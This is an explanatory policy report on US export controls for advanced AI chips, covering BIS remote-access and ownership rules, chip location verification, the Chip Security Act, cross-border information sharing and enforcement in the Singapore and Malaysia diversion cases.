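A supplier may need a licence even if the customer has access to less than 12 million TPP. An older control, from 2023, requires a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now says this has always covered data centres where such an entity bought the chips or is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. If a small data centre has 200 H100s and rents 120 to one Chinese company, that customer has access to only 1.9 million TPP but 60% of the capacity, so on BIS's reading the supplier needed a licence for the chips.

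BIS has told companies that broke the older control under this reading to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, Holland & Knight report. Many had assumed that these rentals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about past deals contestable. BIS's May 2025 warning about data centres that trained models for Chinese companies gives that view some support. The warning relied on the agency's rules on military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). If every data centre with a Chinese majority user already needed a licence, it is odd that BIS did not say so then.

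Under the new control, an operator already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Applying by that date is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect it to mean more than 12 million TPP.

The rule excludes computing power used only by commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The exclusion does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. To use the exclusion, a supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer receives and what checks the supplier made. The exclusion is unsettled because, as Katten notes, the rule's introduction seems to require operators serving recommender systems to get a licence after 90 days.

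### From the customer to BIS

Suppose a data-centre operator in Japan orders 1,000 H100s from a server maker. Japan is not one of the five countries, so whether the server maker needs a licence depends mainly on the operator's customers. The information moves in this order:

1. The operator checks whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. It also needs to ask what large customers are doing. The control can apply if an Indian customer, for example, trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it.
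2. The operator gives the server maker information about these checks. Under the rule, suppliers "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about them.
3. The server maker keeps the information so that it can show BIS why it believed the sale was lawful. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) advises exporters to keep their records for at least five years.
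4. If the server maker ships without a licence, it must tell the operator in writing that certain later uses will need BIS authorisation. It must also tell the operator to follow the BIS guidance on knowing its customers.
5. If the operator later gives restricted companies more than 12 million TPP, it must obtain a licence itself. This applies even if the servers never move and the operator took no part in the original export.

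An operator might refuse to answer the server maker's questions, perhaps because it has promised its customers confidentiality. BIS treats a refusal, or an inability to answer, as a red flag. If the server maker goes ahead without resolving that red flag, BIS presumes that it knows about a forbidden use. The server maker must find the answer elsewhere, apply for a licence or abandon the sale, even though the refusal doesn't prove that the operator has Chinese customers.

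The rule is less clear about how much the operator must disclose. It requires information about the operator's checks, which might mean a customer list or only a description of the procedure and its results. An independent auditor could inspect the list and report a conclusion to the server maker without naming the customers, but this would satisfy the rule only if BIS accepted it as "sufficient".

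Most of this information stays with companies:

| Record | Who prepares it | When BIS receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Results of customer checks | Data-centre operator, then supplier | When BIS asks |
| Report on a sale to an American-owned buyer in the five countries | Supplier | Every month in which there was a sale |
| Licence application | Whoever ships the chips or changes their use | Before the transaction |
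| Recommender-system filing | Supplier | When the supplier relies on the exclusion |
| Voluntary self-disclosure | A company that believes it broke the rules | When the company decides to send it |

For the sale to Japan, the supplier files no monthly report under the new rule. If the operator's customer list changes a year later, BIS may hear about it only if the operator applies for a licence or an official asks.

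The duties will work best on suppliers and operators who avoid learning too much about their customers, since ignorance no longer protects them. They are weaker against deliberate fraud, because a shell company can give false answers to any extra questions. In the Singapore and Super Micro cases, prosecutors allege that buyers gave false assurances to suppliers who did ask. Katten advises operators to write bans on restricted use and resale into their contracts, along with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It also suggests tracking the computing power given to each group of related customers across linked sites, which would give auditors records to compare with the declarations.

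### Reporting each resale

The monthly reports cover a narrow set of sales, while CNAS's proposed notification duty would apply to exports, re-exports and ownership transfers of controlled chips generally. BIS could then trace the chain of owners for each batch and see who last reported having it.

The Singapore money-laundering charges cover 917 servers that Aperia International allegedly resold in 41 transactions. Under a rule requiring notice to BIS of each resale, honest parties would have sent 41 notices naming the new owners. Even if dishonest parties had sent none, the register would still have listed Aperia as the owner, and an inspector could have asked Aperia to produce the 917 servers. The inspector would need serial numbers and a reliable way to check them, because the Super Micro defendants allegedly showed inspectors replicas with the right labels.

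A notification duty would also require Singaporean and Malaysian companies to tell an American agency, BIS, when they sell chips to each other. BIS can claim authority over the chips, but it would need local cooperation to find out who had failed to report.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification can supply evidence that doesn't depend on a reseller's honesty. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip from a known place. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and returns it. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

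No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

maximum distance = 300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150 × *t* kilometres

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It therefore cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Light is slower in optical fibre, at roughly 200 kilometres a millisecond, so the chip is probably less than 1,000 kilometres away.

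Indirect cables, busy networks and the time the chip takes to sign the number all lengthen the round trip, which enlarges the area where the chip could be but cannot make a distant chip look close. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the limit on the chip's distance. A reply after 40 milliseconds gives a limit of 6,000 kilometres, which includes most of China, although the chip might be nearby on a slow connection. Using several landmarks can narrow the area because the chip must lie within the limit set by each one.

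Location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out. A network that is adequate for ordinary use may be too slow for this.

The method also locates a chip only indirectly, through its secret key. If smugglers could extract the key, a computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond, and there may be an innocent reason for that. Location checks could not have settled whether Megaspeed's missing processors were in storage or in China, but they would have shown which processors were running in the declared data centres. They could also have exposed the alleged Super Micro replicas, because a replica with a copied label could not sign a message. They would not show who was renting a chip or what for.

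### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some form of diversion check compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with the techniques available at the time.

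The committee's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. Commerce would choose among them, so it would not necessarily require a tracking function in every chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. She says she has no legal experience, but the Super Micro case supports her point because it shows that an inspection can fail if people at the site have time to arrange what the inspector sees.

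Chip manufacturers would also have to pass credible information about possible diversion to the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The November BIS rule covers what suppliers should find out before a sale. The bill would require manufacturers to report credible signs of possible diversion that they learn of afterwards, for example that a customer has registered one of their chips for technical support from the wrong country. It would also have Commerce study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

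The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had approved attaching it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on sales to China. People familiar with the negotiations said that he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed and that the three measures had changed little. The measures had already passed the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for the last half century.

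Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers who report smuggling between 10% and 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in April 2025. It is not one of the three measures that Eastland names in the defence package. Rewards might draw reports from people whom no questionnaire reaches, such as warehouse workers who see others swapping labels. The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip. But an informant in Malaysia or Taiwan would want protection from an employer there, and an American law has limited power to provide it.

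### Industry's objections

Companies' most immediate complaint is cost. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators have to measure computing power across sites and customers, and that their existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need. Firms that sell compliance advice have some interest in stressing the difficulty, but some terms are undefined, and a small cloud company will find it harder than Microsoft would to trace the owners of every customer. The 12 million TPP threshold reduces the burden somewhat because an operator can turn away large restricted customers and avoid most close calculations. A clear rule on combining customers would help more.

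The security objection to location verification is that any function that lets outsiders query a chip could contain a flaw, and attackers would have a strong reason to look for one. Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that its chips should have no backdoors or kill switches. Supporters can reply that a location check needs only a signed response and a clock, not the power to switch a chip off remotely or read its data. That is a good answer to the objection about kill switches, but independent testing would still have to show that a particular design is secure.

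Foreign customers may also distrust chips that report to an American company or agency. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, while American lawmakers were calling for chips to be tracked. Buyers in friendly countries could also worry about their commercial secrets. A landmark run by the host government or an independent body could reduce these concerns, since the exporter might need to know only whether the chip was in the permitted region.

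The objection that tracking isn't feasible seems weaker than it once was. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Industry groups were opposing the bill at the time. The report is second-hand, and tracking that is technically doable could still be expensive or easy to tamper with.

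### What companies may tell one another

If Dell, Super Micro and Asus had compared their orders from the Aperia Group, they might have noticed that the group had ordered more than its data centres could hold. However, the three companies compete, and competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts exchanges that could help rivals coordinate prices, output or customers. Sharing their order books would be risky, but a specific warning that a buyer had given a false installation address would be easier to justify.

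Each company also needs to decide on its own how to respond, because if several manufacturers agreed to stop supplying a buyer, the buyer could accuse them of an unlawful boycott. A neutral body could reduce this risk by collecting orders in confidence, comparing them with each site's power supply and alerting suppliers only when the two did not match. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives American banks legal protection when they share suspicions of money laundering with one another. The law firms' accounts of the November rule describe no equivalent for chip sellers.

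Contracts can prevent a company from warning others about diversion even when the law allows it. A cloud company may have promised not to name its customers, and a server maker may have agreed not to disclose a buyer's plans. Many confidentiality clauses allow disclosure when the law requires it, but a voluntary tip to a competitor would not usually qualify. New contracts could permit companies to share evidence of diversion with other suppliers and named authorities.

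When records concern people, data-protection law also applies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects a director's passport details or the identity of a human owner, but not a company's name as such. An operator in Germany cannot cite the American rule as its "legal obligation" to process such data, because the GDPR counts only obligations under EU or member-state law. It may be able to rely on its legitimate interests instead, if it shares no more than it needs to and those interests outweigh the person's. Sending the data to the United States requires a further legal basis. Because allegations of crime are more sensitive still, a shared blacklist of suspected smugglers would face stricter limits than a list of companies.

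A supplier has more freedom to volunteer its own sales records to a foreign government. Invoices and customer declarations are not ordinarily controlled technology, so export law would not usually stop Dell from giving them to Singapore's police. Confidentiality and privacy law may still apply, and the supplier's lawyers might advise against sharing documents while American prosecutors are investigating the same sales. Singapore's police can order a company in Singapore to produce its records. If the records are at a manufacturer's headquarters in Texas and the manufacturer refuses to share them, the police need help from the American authorities.

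## How can one government pass information to another?

Singapore's police have been asking for that kind of help since July 2025. They needed Super Micro's records to trace servers beyond Malaysia, but the company gave them limited cooperation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). On 7 July the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers asked American officials to secure the company's cooperation, and from September the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. Super Micro disputes this account, saying that it worked openly with the authorities in Singapore, Taiwan and the United States and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to RedState's *Singapore’s Nvidia Revelations Raise New Questions About Commerce’s Paused Chip Probe* (2026).

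The ministry did not say which legal channel the police used. The channel affects what information American officials may hand over, how long they take and whether a Singapore court can use it.

### Five channels

Few of these channels have binding deadlines, so the speeds below are only rough guides.

| Channel | What usually passes | Typical speed | Use in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal exchange between enforcement agencies | Tips, names, addresses and serial numbers that an agency already has | Hours to weeks | Mostly as a lead |
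| Customs mutual assistance | Declarations, invoices and records of shipments | Weeks to months | Sometimes, if the agreement and the supplying country allow it |
| Mutual legal assistance | Company and bank records, witness statements, results of searches | Months, sometimes more than a year | Yes; this is its main purpose |
| Exchange between financial intelligence units | Suspicious payments and the people behind accounts | Days to months | Usually only as a lead |
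| Classified intelligence liaison | Intelligence reports, or warnings based on them | Hours if urgent; much longer if officials must first remove secrets | Rarely |

An informal exchange starts when an investigator contacts a counterpart abroad, often through an embassy. The counterpart can share what its own law allows, but usually cannot force a company to hand over records at a foreign colleague's request. It can also open its own investigation. The FBI had no power to search the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, but Indonesian officials raided it earlier in 2026 as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. They found unused server racks with the chips missing, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

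Customs services exchange information under mutual assistance agreements, such as the one the United States and Singapore signed in 2014. The requesting service identifies a shipment and the customs offence it suspects. The other service searches its declarations and may ask the exporter for documents. This process suits diversion cases, which often depend on comparing two countries' customs entries. However, these agreements cover breaches of customs law, and a country can usually refuse a request that would harm its security or expose business secrets.

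For evidence that a company will not give up voluntarily, the police need mutual legal assistance. If Singapore wanted Super Micro's shipping records for a trial, the request would go through these steps:

1. Singapore's police and prosecutors describe the suspected crime, the records they need and how the two are connected.
2. The Attorney-General's Chambers sends the request to the US Justice Department.
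3. The Justice Department checks it and asks a federal judge for an order. American law allows this even without a treaty between the two countries.
4. Super Micro hands over the records, and American officials return them with whatever certification the Singapore court requires.

A review panel appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to handle foreign requests for internet records. Many countries also help only if the alleged conduct would be a crime under their own law. An American request to Singapore about exports made without a US licence could fail that test, while one about lying to Dell to obtain servers would probably pass.

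Financial intelligence units receive banks' reports of suspicious payments. More than 170 belong to the Egmont Group, which runs a secure network for exchanging information. A unit that receives a report from another unit needs the sender's permission before passing it to prosecutors or using it for another purpose. In Singapore's money-laundering case, such an exchange might show who abroad paid for the 917 servers. To prove it, prosecutors would then need to obtain the bank records through mutual legal assistance.

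Intelligence agencies can warn a partner before there is enough evidence for a formal request. The main restriction is originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass intelligence on without the supplier's consent. An agency can get around some of the secrecy by sending only a company name and address, without revealing how it learned them, so that the local police can gather their own evidence. Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, writes in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that these channels "remain narrow and ad hoc" on AI, even among the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). He wants a standing arrangement that includes the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Those countries make chips or chip-making equipment, so his list leaves out Singapore and Malaysia, where a warning about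 a diverted server might be most useful.

BIS may also lack the intelligence that a partner needs. Chung says the agency depends on one-off emails, briefing books and calls from the intelligence services. He proposes seconding about ten intelligence specialists to it, partly so that officials can clear reports for partners faster.

### Confidential company files

An agency that wants to share a company's file must first check whether the law allows it. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires BIS to keep licence applications, licensing decisions and evidence from its investigations out of public view. The Act also protects information that BIS obtains or provides under an international agreement. The Secretary of Commerce can release protected information after deciding that this is in the national interest.

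The Act restricts public disclosure, so it does not plainly forbid giving a file to a foreign government in confidence. But a separate law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. BIS would therefore need a legal basis for sharing the file, and would probably want the recipient to promise to keep it confidential.

The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can demand protected files from BIS, including its file about a shipment, while the government of the country that the shipment passed through can only ask. A 2025 amendment also requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks and on certain licence applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

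The Justice Department must also keep secret the evidence put before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to indict. A judge can release it to a foreign court or prosecutor for a criminal investigation, but only if the US government asks. Because of the Super Micro prosecution, grand jury secrecy may have covered some of the records that Singapore wanted, though no official has confirmed this. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, declined to speculate and said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for giving or withholding information, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

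The European Union's export-control regulation takes its confidentiality rules from EU law on customs cooperation. Officials may share another member state's information only with people who need it for their duties. They need that state's consent to use the information for anything else or to send it outside the EU. If German officials held a Dutch record about a server, they would need the Netherlands' consent before giving the record to BIS.

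Japan's Customs Act lets the finance minister give information to a foreign customs service that offers similar help, protects secrets as Japan does and uses the information only for its own duties. The foreign government needs Japan's separate consent to use the information in a criminal case, which Japan cannot give if the conduct would not be a crime under Japanese law. A Japanese customs record might therefore lead American officials to inspect a data centre even if American prosecutors cannot use the record.

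### How an end-use check works

An end-use check lets BIS collect information abroad without waiting for another government to do it. An analyst in the United States uses export records, licence files and intelligence to choose a shipment. The US embassy, or in some countries the host government, then writes to the company, names the transactions and asks for a visit.

Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* describes what happens during a check. The officer meets someone who knows the business and someone who knows the particular transactions. The company has to produce records such as air waybills, invoices and customs declarations. The officer also asks to see the item, or evidence of what happened to it, and compares its use with what the exporter told BIS.

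The visit can go ahead only if the host government allows American officials to work on its territory and the company lets them in. US regulations oblige foreign recipients of controlled items to produce their records, but a BIS officer abroad cannot force entry. Singapore's ministry described the June 2025 check at Megaspeed as voluntary. Companies are under pressure to cooperate because BIS can restrict their future supplies.

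After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision. "Favorable" means the company is following the rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a breach, which should lead to an investigation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company refused, could not be found or could not account for the item.

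BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if it cannot verify the company through a check, even without finding that the company did anything wrong. Diaz Trade Law notes that a listing could result from smuggling or from a receptionist failing to pass on the embassy's letter. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exceptions for shipments to that company. For shipments that need no licence, they must first get a signed statement in which the company agrees to future checks. If the host government is still blocking the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the Entity List.

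That last step punishes a company for its government's decision. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule could themselves face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system.

A check is useful only if BIS follows it up. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia and Belarus. Of 676 checks, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks produced no investigative lead. BIS should have put the parties to all 94 unverified checks on an internal watch list within days, but it left out 15 and took more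 than a year to add another 23.

In one case, a company did not answer the request and had no premises at the Hong Kong address where the goods were supposed to go. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. The auditors also found that 111 of the 157 checks they sampled had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the BIS case system. Staff later found documents for most of these, but for seven they could not find even the officer's report. Such gaps would limit what BIS could give a partner such as Singapore. AI chips may get more attention than the goods in this audit, but the auditors had found similar weaknesses in 2020.

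### Too few inspectors

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of them, about 3%, took place before shipment. The inspector general calculated that the checks in 2022 and 2023 covered less than 1% of exported items each year.

The agency's export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks. At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said there were only 11 of these officers, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. If 11 officers made all of those checks, they averaged about 147 each, or nearly three a week, often in several countries. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, told the hearing that new funding would allow more officers abroad.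 Asked about China, he said he had not yet seen evidence that requests for checks were being blocked for extended periods, but agreed that a year's delay would be unreasonable.

The administration has since asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $235 million to $450 million for fiscal year 2027. The request would add 40 export control officers abroad and nearly 290 enforcement agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* puts the proposed increase in enforcement staff at 370, so the two summaries probably count posts differently. Congress decides the final amount. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026 but does not say how many of them work abroad.

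Even 51 officers could visit only a small share of buyers, so tips from host governments about which sites to inspect would still matter.

### What Singapore and Malaysia can enforce

Singapore controls exports of strategic goods under its own law, which follows lists that groups of countries have agreed on. It does not enforce controls that another country imposes alone, though it expects companies to take them into account. Its server cases therefore rest on fraud and related offences, which carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

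The most useful information the United States can send is therefore often the buyer's original declaration, which is in the American supplier's files. If BIS told Singapore only that a trader had sent 100 servers to China without an American licence, the police might have no offence to investigate. They could investigate possible fraud if BIS added that the trader had promised Dell to keep the servers in Singapore.

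In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check companies in Singapore. He said the government knew exactly how Singapore's data centres were using advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. A week later he said the two governments were working out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", The Straits Times reported. Singapore would provide access and information, and American officials would apply American law.

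The offer is most useful for chips that stay in Singapore. But most of the Nvidia chips sold through Singapore never enter the country, and Singapore's inspectors cannot visit a server that was shipped directly to Malaysia. For those sales, Singapore can supply the trading company's contracts, bank records and declarations, but someone else has to locate the servers.

American officials have welcomed the offer. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised Singapore's "responsiveness" and its record of working with US export officials, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. He left questions about current investigations to the Commerce and Justice departments. His praise therefore does not resolve Singapore's complaint about the Justice Department and the FBI.

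Since 14 July 2025, Malaysian law has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country. The government relied on a part of the Strategic Trade Act that covers unlisted goods when a company knows or suspects that someone will misuse them. The company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before the shipment. A trader who sends servers from Johor to Shenzhen without a permit can therefore break Malaysian law even if he lied to no one. This makes it easier for Malaysia to help American prosecutors, because the conduct may be an offence in both countries.

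Enforcing the permit rule is harder. The rule came too late to cover the servers that Singapore's police began tracing in February 2025. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country, Ang reported. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that Malaysia had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips in breach of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, and he wanted to know who had re-exported chips and to see the shipping manifests, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

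His request is reasonable as a standard for prosecution, but smugglers may have filed false manifests or none. Malaysia can also look for evidence itself, since its customs service has the import records and its officials can enter the data centres. Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local unit. With American records of serial numbers and buyers, those officials would know which servers to look for.

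### When a partner cannot act on a tip

Some American allies have fewer legal powers to stop a suspicious sale than the United States does. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the powers of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The last column below applies the survey's findings to a tip from BIS.

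| Power | What allies had in early 2025 | What this means for a tip |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on listed goods | All could control goods beyond the lists agreed in international groups | An ally can stop a chip at its border if it has listed that chip |
| Controls on named buyers | None in the EU outside sanctions; narrower lists than the American one in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Naming a Chinese front company may not be enough to block a sale |
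| Controls on end use | Mostly limited to military uses and weapons of mass destruction, with a possible exception for the EU | Officials may need evidence of a weapons link, even if the buyer is lying |
| Controls on services | Only for weapons of mass destruction | Officials usually cannot use export law to stop technical help to a commercial AI developer |
| Controls on foreign-made goods abroad | No meaningful equivalent to the foreign direct product rule | An ally may lose authority when the server leaves its territory |

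Suppose BIS warns German officials that a company in Munich is about to sell servers to a commercial AI laboratory in Shenzhen. If the chips are on the EU's export control list, Germany can require a licence and refuse to grant it. If they are not, and nobody can show a military use, the officials may have to allow the export. They could still investigate the company for lying on a customs form, as Singapore did with its traders.

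Several governments have since gained or used wider powers. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its list of restricted buyers, so CSIS's finding that no ally had publicly done this is out of date. Japan widened its end-use controls for conventional weapons in October 2025. In November the EU added certain advanced computing circuits and chip-making equipment to its control list without waiting for the international group that normally sets the list to agree. BIS reports that new American trade agreements with several countries require them to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement, but it concedes that gaps remain, especially for chip-making equipment.

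A partner with the legal power to act may still act slowly. CSIS points out that Japan and the Netherlands already had the authority to restrict chip-making equipment when the United States did so in October 2022. They announced their plans in March 2023, and their controls took effect in July and September. Chinese buyers used the delay to stockpile equipment. China imported $5 billion of it in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, mostly from those two countries.

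## How are changes in the ownership of AI firms followed across borders?

A foreign buyer that acquires an AI firm gains control of its chips and model weights without any shipment that border officials could stop, and usually keeps most of the staff. Governments follow such deals through company registers, stock-exchange filings and investment screening, in which officials review foreign purchases for security risks. These sources define ownership differently, so two officials can examine the same firm and disagree about whether it is Chinese.

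### Four tests of ownership

| Test | Question | Main use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate parent | Where does the company at the top of the chain have its headquarters? | US controls on AI chips | Influence from several large shareholders, none of which is a parent |
| Majority ownership | Do restricted companies own at least half of the firm? | US Treasury sanctions; the BIS Affiliates Rule | A 49% shareholder that chooses the management |
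| Control | Can an investor decide important matters, whatever its share? | Investment screening | Informal influence that no contract records |
| Beneficial ownership | Which people ultimately own or control the firm? | Laws against money laundering | People who hide behind others, or hold less than the reporting threshold (often 25%) |

A firm can fall under one ownership test but not another. If a Shenzhen group that is not on the Entity List owns all of a cloud company in Singapore, the cloud company falls under the ultimate-parent test but not the majority test. If a Dubai company that is on the Entity List owns 60% of it instead, it falls under the majority test but not the ultimate-parent test, because the United Arab Emirates is not under a US arms embargo.

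### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The United States currently applies the ultimate-parent test to AI chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that suppliers need a licence to send these chips to any company with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. They also need one if the recipient's ultimate parent is there, even if the recipient itself is in a country such as Malaysia. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), the guidance also applies to servers and other products that contain the chips.

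The licence requirement dates from November 2023, but many exporters had reason to doubt that it still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it to another section of the regulations, and when BIS abandoned that rule in May 2025, it did not clearly say what would happen to the older requirement. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, advises companies that took this as a general relaxation to review their recent sales. For a year, some suppliers may have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad believing they needed no licence, and the governments of the countries hosting those subsidiaries would have had even less reason to suspect a problem.

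The guidance is clearest about new orders. In the example of the European start-up bought by a Shenzhen company, suppliers would need a licence for the start-up's next order. The guidance is less clear about the several hundred chips the start-up already has. BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. The November 2026 rule on data centres covers changes of use after export, but several hundred H100s fall below its threshold. BIS might hear of the takeover only when the start-up next tried to buy something and the supplier asked who owned it.

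BIS also collects some ownership information through licence applications. Under a rule that BIS (2026) published in January, applicants for licences to export certain AI chips must list any remote users in China or seven other places, and any remote users elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, an Entity List entry covered the named company and its branches in the same country, but not a legally separate subsidiary abroad. A listed company could keep buying through a new firm until BIS listed that firm too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign firm in which listed companies own at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

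The rule adds their holdings together. In BIS's example, listed company A owns 35% of company C, and listed company B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the rule covers C, and the stricter of the two owners' licensing terms applies. C also owns 50% of company D. Multiplying along the chain would give A and B only a quarter of D:

50% × 50% = 25%

BIS does not multiply. Once the rule covers C, it treats C like a listed owner, so it covers D as well.

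Control without majority ownership does not trigger the rule, even if a listed company owns 49% of a firm and appoints all its directors. BIS does, however, regard a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that the agency has confirmed both points.

Sellers do most of the work and bear most of the risk. A seller that ships to a covered firm without a required licence is liable even if it did not know who owned the firm. If it knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot tell how much, it must settle the question, apply for a licence or find an exception that applies. BIS admits that ownership structures in some countries are opaque and that accurate data can be hard to get. Sellers must therefore establish facts that foreign governments may have on file but will not share with them.

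The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and it would have returned automatically the next day if BIS had not extended the suspension. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without changing the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the new date matches the extension of a trade truce in which the United States agreed to suspend the rule and China agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earths.

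Lawyers disagree about when the suspension ends. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* says the rule is expected to take effect on 10 January, while Dechert and Crowell & Moring say the suspension runs through that day. Crowell & Moring also say the duty to investigate unclear ownership percentages applies during the suspension. This seems to conflict with the original stay, which suspended every change the rule had made, including the red flag that creates this duty.

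### A firm with two listed shareholders

Suppose a cloud company has its headquarters in Singapore. Company A owns 30% of it, Company B owns 25%, and the Singaporean founder owns the remaining 45%. A and B are both Chinese companies on the Entity List.

The majority test requires one sum:

30% + 25% = 55%

Neither shareholder has a majority alone, but together they own more than 50%, so the Affiliates Rule would cover the company. The rule is suspended as of early December 2026, so it has no legal effect.

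The ultimate-parent test requires more facts. BIS's May guidance gives no percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent. If A and B are unrelated and neither can direct the company, it probably has no Chinese parent, especially as the founder holds 45%. But if one Shenzhen group owns both A and B, it holds 55% through them and is the ultimate parent. Suppliers would then already need a licence for AI chips, whatever happens to the Affiliates Rule.

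| Change to the facts | Majority test, if in force | Ultimate-parent test |
|---|---|---|
| None: A and B are unrelated | Covered (55%) | Probably not covered |
| One Shenzhen group owns A and B | Covered (55%) | Covered |
| A is not on the Entity List | Not covered (25%) | Probably not covered |
| B is not on the list, and a contract lets A appoint most directors | Not covered (30%) | Open to argument |

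A Singapore shareholder register might show only the names A and B. An official would need Chinese records showing who owns A and B to tell the first row from the second, and would need a copy of the contract to spot the last row.

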